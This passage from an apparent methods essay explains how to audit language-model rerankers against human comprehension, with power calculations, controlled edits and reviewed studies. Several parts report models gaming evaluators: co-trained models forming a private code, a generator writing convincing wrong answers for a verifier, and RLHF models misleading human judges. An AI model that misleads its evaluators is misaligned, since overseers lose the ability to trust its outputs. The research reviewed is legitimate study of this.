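Choosing from a set is also harder than judging a pair. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They planted a specific error in a copy of each piece of work and checked whether a judge scored the original higher. When judges scored whole pieces of work, none rated the original higher in more than 55% of cases for reasoning, tool use or reports. Accuracy dropped further when the original had to outscore four to seven faulty copies at once, and it dropped most when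 the judge had to read the agent's long record of steps, not just the final report.

Some of that drop is unavoidable. A judge that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with independent mistakes, would rank the original above all five faulty copies only 33% of the time. The same calculation applies to a reranker, so a listener's accuracy on pairs will overstate how often it finds the best of ten candidates. The planted errors give Wang and colleagues a definite right answer, but they test whether a judge notices errors. An answer can be muddled without containing an error, so the test doesn't show whether a judge can recognize the clearer answer.

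### A listener that learns together with the generator

If the speaker and listener train together, they can also develop a shared language that people don't understand. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) showed this in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, using the clip-art scenes of Mike and Jenny that Andreas and Klein had used. A speaker described one of two similar scenes, and a listener trained alongside it picked the scene. The researchers then tested the same descriptions on people, collecting 400 judgements per speaker, and on a *fixed listener*. They had trained this listener beforehand on human-written captions chosen to tell two scenes apart, and did not update it afterwards.

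| Speaker | Listener trained with it | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Ordinary captioner | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on the listener's success | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Captioner trained on captions and success together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranker over ordinary captions | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The pair with its own code communicated almost perfectly, but people did no better than guessing. This is not very surprising, because the speaker had never seen English. The results for the captioners in the third and fourth rows are more worrying. These captioners started from or trained on English captions, but learning from the listener's success still made them less useful to people than a captioner that ignored the other scene.

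The reranker drew 20 captions from an unchanged captioner and learned only to choose among them. The listener trained with it picked the right scene 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the listener trained with the captioner in the fourth row, but people understood the reranker's captions best of all.

The speaker and listener can develop a private code even when the speaker only reranks good text. Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When only the rule for choosing captions was trained on the listener's success, the listener identified the scene 88% of the time and people 92%. When both models could also adjust how they processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. One chosen caption, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the listener picked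 correctly, perhaps because the two models had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat or the brightness of the picture. The speaker weight λ would not prevent this, since the caption is fluent, accurate and ordinary.

A fixed listener can't form such an agreement, because its interpretation of "Mike has a hat" never changes. Training it separately, on text that people wrote for one another, also makes it less likely to share the generator's habits from the start. In the table, the fixed listener's results follow the human results closely, while those of listeners trained with their speakers do not.

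It became a less reliable guide once speakers learned from it. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with the fixed listener's success as the reward:

| Speaker trained against the fixed listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained captioner, kept close to the original | 81% | 75% |
| Captioner trained on captions and success together | 80% | 68% |
| Reranker that learns to score captions directly | 93% | 86% |
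| Reranker that learns to predict the listener | 88% | 87% |

The fixed listener now overstated human success for all four captioners, by as much as 12 points. The second captioner's success rate started at 71% with both audiences, then rose to 80% with the fixed listener and fell to 68% with people. With 400 judgements, that 3-point drop could be chance. Kirchner and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this failure. When they rewarded a generator only for its verifier's score, it learned to write convincing wrong answers.

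Keeping the listener fixed prevents the two models from drifting together, but it also preserves the listener's mistakes. A generator can learn to exploit those mistakes, and a large pool of candidates can include answers that score well because of them. If a developer starts by only reranking answers and later trains the generator on the winners, the listener will have different candidates to judge. Its scores may not agree with people's judgments of the new candidates as they did before, and the developer can only find out by testing with readers again.

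## Auditing the reranker against human readers

An audit compares a listener model's scores with how well people do when they read the same answers. Developers need one before they rely on a reranker, and another whenever they change the generator, the listener model or the audience. An audit has four steps:

1. Choose the human outcome that will count as success.
2. Give different readers different candidates for the same request.
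3. Test more of the requests where the reranker is likely to matter, and correct for this when working out its overall effect.
4. Compare the readers' results with the listener's scores.

### Choosing what to measure

The usual outcomes are comprehension scores, judgements of whether an answer is correct, reading time and preference. Developers should choose a main outcome before collecting data, or they may report whichever one makes the reranker look best. Comprehension questions suit a letter about someone's tenancy. For a maths solution that readers must check, judgements of correctness are better, and the test should include plenty of wrong solutions, as OpenAI's 45-second test did. Reading time is hard to interpret without accuracy, because people who give up also finish quickly.

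In their trial of simplified texts, Guidroz and colleagues wrote two multiple-choice questions for each original text without seeing the simplified version. Questions written from one version tend to favour it, since that version is sure to contain the answers. Their questions may therefore favour the originals slightly, which makes the gain they found from simplification more convincing.

Three pilot studies led to changes in the final study's design. With long texts, people searched for the answers instead of reading, so the final texts were shorter. Free-text answers were often too brief to be useful, possibly because paid participants hurry. People who already knew a subject could answer from memory, so the final study excluded anyone who reported an educational background in it. Another precaution is to give the questions to a few people who haven't read any version of the text and see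 how many they can answer.

Someone can also understand a text and still be misinformed if the text is wrong, so the answer key should come from a reliable source, not from the candidate. Developers can't count on readers to notice errors. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, had laypeople rate how faithful health summaries seemed, but separately checked the summaries against the medical abstracts.

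### Assigning candidates to readers

A person who has read one explanation of a problem will probably find the next one easier, so each reader should see only one candidate per request, chosen at random. Every group of readers should also get the same requests, so that no group does better just because its requests were easier.

The *ReLay* study shows what can go wrong without random assignment. Fifty people read three expert-written summaries of medical research, then three that a language model had personalised for them. They understood the personalised summaries better and rated them higher. But the expert summaries always came first, so practice may have helped participants understand the personalised ones. Participants also asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research before reading each personalised summary, so they may have learned from the chat rather than the summary.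 Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, only 50 stayed to the end, and they may have been the most interested. The result supports the combination of chatbot and summary but can't show how much the summary contributed.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes four candidates for each request, and each reader answers one comprehension question about one candidate.

| Answer shown | Readers who understand it |
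|---|---|
| Random candidate | 60% |
| Reranker's pick | 66% |
| Best candidate | 80% |

A perfect reranker would add 20 points and this one adds 6, so its recovery is 6/20, or 30%.

Establishing even the 6-point gain takes a lot of readers. With n independent readings in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 · √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) / n]

For n = 200, the margin of error is about 9 points. If the audit found a 6-point gain, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. An audit of this size would detect a real 6-point gain only about a quarter of the time.

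The usual target is an 80% chance of detection, which is called 80% *power*. It requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.06² ≈ 1,000

readings per group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. Even then, the margin is about 4 points, so if the audit found a 6-point gain, recovery could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%.

The readings also have to cover enough requests. If the reranker's effect varies across requests with a standard deviation of 20 points, that variation alone gives a margin of error of about 9 points with 20 requests, however many people read each answer. With 500 requests, the margin falls below 2 points.

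Guidroz and colleagues had 4,563 readers but only 31 texts. Their 95% interval for the average gain, 1.6 to 6.3 points, is based on differences between readers, so it gives little information about how much the gain would change with other texts. The largest gain, 14.6 points on biomedical articles, is based on five texts and ten questions. Scores on three of those questions rose by 38, 28 and 28 points, which would account for roughly two-thirds of that gain.

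Estimating the best candidate's 80% requires one group of readers to pick the candidate and another to score it. If 60% of readers would understand each of the four candidates, choosing between them can't help. But if ten people read each candidate, the highest score will still be about 76% on average, by luck. A developer who took that as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the reranker had missed a 16-point gain.

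The solution is to pick the best candidate using one group of readers and measure it with another group, whose average in this case would be 60%. When the candidates really do differ, this method can err in the other direction. If the first group is small, its results will sometimes favor the wrong candidate, so the second group's results will understate the ceiling and make the reranker's recovery look too high. Adding readers to the first group reduces this error.

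### Which requests to test

If the reranker picks the default answer, which people would have seen anyway, it has no effect on that request, so there is no need to test it. Suppose a cautious reranker replaces the default for only 30% of requests and raises comprehension on those from 50% to 70%. The overall gain is 6 points, but testing only the changed answers would take about 90 readings per group, compared with 1,000 for testing all requests. With a large pool of answers, the reranker will nearly always replace the default, so skipping unchanged answers reduces the number of readings much less.

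It also makes sense to test more of the requests where several listener models disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose these make up a fifth of all requests and the developer makes them half of the audit:

| Requests | Share of all requests | Share of the audit | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners agree | 80% | 50% | +10 points |
| Listeners disagree | 20% | 50% | −10 points |

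A simple average over the audit would give a gain of zero. The correct gain is 6 points, found by weighting each row by its share of all requests (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6). This audit needs about 36% more readings than a plain random sample to estimate the overall gain equally well, but for the same total it has two and a half times as many readings on the disputed requests, where the reranker does harm.

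Landesberg found that, with GPT-5 as the judge, choosing prompts at random worked better than concentrating on close calls, where the listener's top two scores are nearly equal. Favouring close calls raised the variance of the estimated recovery by 20% when the audit covered a quarter of the prompts, and doubled it when the audit covered half. With labels for only 10% of the 5,000 prompts, random sampling put recovery at 23%, close to the 21% from all the labels.

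The score margin was a poor guide to how much a correct choice would have improved the result. A large margin sometimes meant that one answer was clearly better, but sometimes all the answers were mediocre and the judge scored one much higher for a bad reason. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score worked better. The width of the intervals had a correlation of 0.26 with this improvement, compared with 0.01 for the margin. Scoring each answer five times and measuring the spread worked equally well. The intervals were too narrow, covering only 74% of the reference scores, but wider ones still tended to mark prompts where a better choice would have mattered.

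A legibility audit should also check whether the reranker's margin, the amount by which its pick outscored the default answer, predicts how much the pick helps human readers. Developers can group requests by margin, then measure how much better readers did with the pick than with the default in each group. If readers gain no more from picks with large margins than from picks with small ones, developers can't use the margin to decide when to trust the reranker.

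### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose the listener gives high scores to long explanations with many headings, but readers do badly with them. The length, the headings or the content could be responsible, and looking at more such answers won't show which. The developer can test this with controlled edits, changing one feature of a candidate while keeping its content the same, then giving both versions to the listener and to people.

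| Suspected cause | Edit |
|---|---|
| Length | Expand short sentences without adding facts |
| Jargon | Replace technical terms with their definitions |
| Repetition | State the conclusion a second time |
| Formatting | Remove headings, bold type and bullet points |

If an edit changes the listener's score but not people's understanding, the score depends on something irrelevant, and if it changes only people's understanding, the score fails to capture something that affects it. Some edits change two things at once. For example, adding definitions usually makes a text longer, so the developer may also need to test a longer version that keeps the jargon.

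In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used this design on six models that judge the quality of recorded speech. The researchers made clips louder, replaced a concise sentence with a wordier one of the same meaning, or used recordings of the same sentence in a different emotional tone. Five of the models could compare two clips, and they received each pair in both orders. Fifteen people compared a sample of the same kinds of pairs. The table shows how often each group preferred the changed clip, counting a tie as half.

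| Change | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Wordier sentence | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

The wordier clips were also longer, so Huo and colleagues tested length separately. The models preferred the concise clip to its original version only 41% of the time when it was padded with silence, and 46% of the time when its speech was repeated. They still preferred the wordier clip in 70% of comparisons with a padded clip of the same length, so they were evidently responding to the richer wording rather than the length. People showed no clear preference, but they heard only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gap between people and the models is uncertain.

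The loudness result shows why preference is a weak standard. People favored the louder clips at least as much as the models did, but turning up the volume doesn't make a speech generator better. A text reranker could similarly agree with people because both favor bold headings, even if the headings don't help anyone understand the text.

Asking the models for their reasons didn't reveal the causes. Their explanations mostly used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody" and rarely mentioned what had changed. One model preferred louder clips, but none of its explanations that Huo and colleagues examined used a word like "loud". So asking a listener why it chose an answer isn't enough. Developers who don't know what to test could have another language model read cases where the scores and the readers disagree and describe possible differences, such as "the clearer answers define a term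 before using it". Each suggestion is only a guess until editing answers to new requests confirms it.

Developers who know which feature matters still have to find out where the listener goes wrong. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) looked for these errors in models that choose a spoken assistant's reply. They kept the user's words the same and changed the tone of voice so that a different reply became appropriate. They tested separately whether a model could identify the emotion, whether it could choose the right reply when told the emotion, and whether it could do the whole task from the recording.

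The same tests work for text. If a listener keeps picking explanations with undefined jargon, a developer can ask it whether a text defines "edema". The developer can also tell it which of two texts defines the word, then ask which text suits a reader who doesn't know it. A listener that answers both questions correctly but still picks the wrong explanation may need a prompt that takes it through those steps. If it gets the first question wrong, a better prompt may not be enough.

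The tests should use the same format as the reranker. Gemini 3 Pro matched two recordings to two replies correctly 84% of the time, but when given only one recording, it chose the right reply 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Huo and colleagues also found that models' preferences were much clearer when they compared clips than when they scored each one alone.

### Trials of simplified text

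Several studies have tested readers to compare model-written explanations with human-written ones. The results depend on which human-written text was used for comparison, so they can look contradictory.

In the trial by Guidroz and colleagues, the simplified texts did better than the originals, which included scientific articles and legal documents. *From complexity to clarity* (2024) also found that people understood simple summaries by a GPT model better than complex texts from the scientific journal *PNAS*. Language models provided part of that evidence by grading people's own summaries of what they had read.

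Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 medical abstracts that already had human-written plain-language summaries and had a language model write six more for each. The 150 participants rated the human and model versions similarly for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness, and the model versions scored as easier on readability formulas. But participants answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human versions.

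Models can improve on text that experts wrote for other experts, but they may not improve on text written for the public. Reranking is closer to the second, harder case, since most of the candidates will already be attempts at a clear explanation.

Guo and colleagues based their comparison on 1,346 sets of answers, including some from people who had failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Only 459 sets passed the stricter quality checks. Careless answers normally hide a difference rather than create one, but with so many of them it is hard to know how large the real difference is.

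Guo and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with people's comprehension in the stricter set, and only QAEval predicted it at the usual significance level. QAEval works by automatic question answering, which is close to what a listener model does. It predicted comprehension about as well as people's own ratings of simplicity did, though both relationships were weak. A score based on how predictable the text was to a GPT model did not predict comprehension. These results modestly support choosing answers with a listener instead of by the generator's probability.

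Studies that collect only opinions would have missed the difference in comprehension. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, editors and laypeople found the model's summaries more readable and judged two-thirds of them acceptable for publication with the reviews, compared with one-third of the human ones. These findings are useful evidence of approval, but they don't show that readers learned more.

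### When readers prefer an answer they misunderstand

The worst case for a reranker is an answer that people like and trust but misunderstand. Simplification can produce such answers by making the original less precise. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientifically trained readers favoured a model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But they also noticed that the model had replaced terms such as "NP-hard" (a specific class of difficult computing problems) with vaguer phrases. A reader who doesn't know the term would find the vaguer version easier and could not tell what was missing.

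Guidroz and colleagues found that simplified texts raised people's confidence in every subject, significantly in most, but the gains in accuracy were often small. They concluded that confidence was "not a good proxy for comprehension". Auditors should therefore ask readers how sure they are and count those who are confident and wrong. Suppose 70% of readers understand candidate A and 72% understand B, but 5% are confidently wrong about A and 20% about B. B scores 2 points higher on comprehension, but it leaves four times as many people with a mistake they are unlikely to check.

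The best-known evidence that training can increase such mistakes is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that a reward model predicts people will like. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at programming or at answering questions about long stories, but people found them more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

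Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training caused much of this, and give the details in a longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens (a few hundred words), which removed the information needed to answer most questions. The reward model didn't see the story at all. In their rerun of the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, and could only make a guess sound well supported.

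When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose along with its reward. They attribute the original failure in simulation entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference. They repeated only one of the original settings and none of the tests on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reply that cutting texts is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source.

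The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. The disputed conditions are also normal for many rerankers. A listener that plays an uninformed reader doesn't have the source either, so any verifier that screens candidates for it needs to read the source.

### Comparing the repairs

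In the example where listeners sometimes disagreed, reranking added 10 points on most requests and took away 10 on the rest. The simplest repair is to *abstain*, which here means showing the default answer whenever the listeners disagree. Another is to have a person choose the answer in those cases. If the person always found the best candidate, and it was 20 points better than the default, the results would be:

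| Policy | Listeners agree (80%) | Listeners disagree (20%) | Overall comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rerank | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Always rerank | +10 | −10 | 66% |
| Abstain when listeners disagree | +10 | 0 | 68% |
| Ask a person when listeners disagree | +10 | +20 | 72% |

Abstaining takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it is usually the best option to try first. However, it can't do better than the default answer, and it doesn't help when the listeners agree on a bad choice. The developer should also test the rule on new requests, because a rule chosen to fit one audit's results will probably perform worse on other requests.

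Asking a person can achieve more, but it is slow, and the person has to judge the right thing. An editor might pick the version they like best, but Balepur and colleagues found that preferences were little better than chance at identifying the more helpful plan. It would be better to have someone from the intended audience try to use the answer. In a chat, the developer could also ask the user a quick question about the explanation and offer a different explanation if they get it wrong.

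People can review only some requests, so developers need to choose carefully which ones to send them. Landesberg tested ways to choose, using stored reference scores in place of a reviewer and selecting a quarter of the prompts for review. Choosing the prompts with the widest score intervals achieved 26% of the improvement that an ideal selection would have made over a random one, while choosing those with the smallest margins achieved 5%.

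Adding listeners helps most when they make different mistakes. Before paying for a new audit, developers can check whether a proposed listener adds anything by using the navigation instructions and human scores that Zhao and colleagues released. Having one listener score the answers repeatedly helps less. Landesberg found a small gain from scoring every answer five times. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, kept 87% of that gain and reduced the calls per request from 20 to 7.7.

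Of these repairs, only retraining changes how the listener judges an answer, and it needs the most human data. One reading per candidate is not enough. Suppose 66% of readers would understand candidate A and 60% would understand candidate B. If one person reads each and only one of them understands, B will look better 44% of the time. A developer who trained the listener only on cases where people seemed to contradict it would include many of these chance results. Several readers per candidate would make the labels more reliable, and the training set should also include cases where the listener was right.

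Adjusting the listener's scores to match human success rates is much easier than retraining, but it doesn't change which answer is chosen if the scores stay in the same order. In Landesberg's tests with five judges, such adjustments raised the overall correlation with the reference by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged. They may still help with abstaining, since a developer can set a threshold more sensibly when a score of 0.8 means that about 80% of readers understand.

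All of these repairs need more human testing, so developers may want a model to do some of the reading. They can check the model by leaving out one human reader at a time and seeing whether the model agrees with the remaining readers as well as that person did. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* allows a rough version of this comparison. Experts and language models ranked summaries of cancer research by relevance, and the study measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.11 among the experts and 0.16 between the models and the experts.

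The models would pass that check, but only because the experts hardly agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another at 0.36, so they seem to share tendencies that the experts don't have. For legibility, developers can use a stricter check by comparing the model's predictions with whether people actually understood. They could then rely on the model alone for the kinds of request where its predictions remain accurate for new readers, while still testing a random sample of those requests with people.
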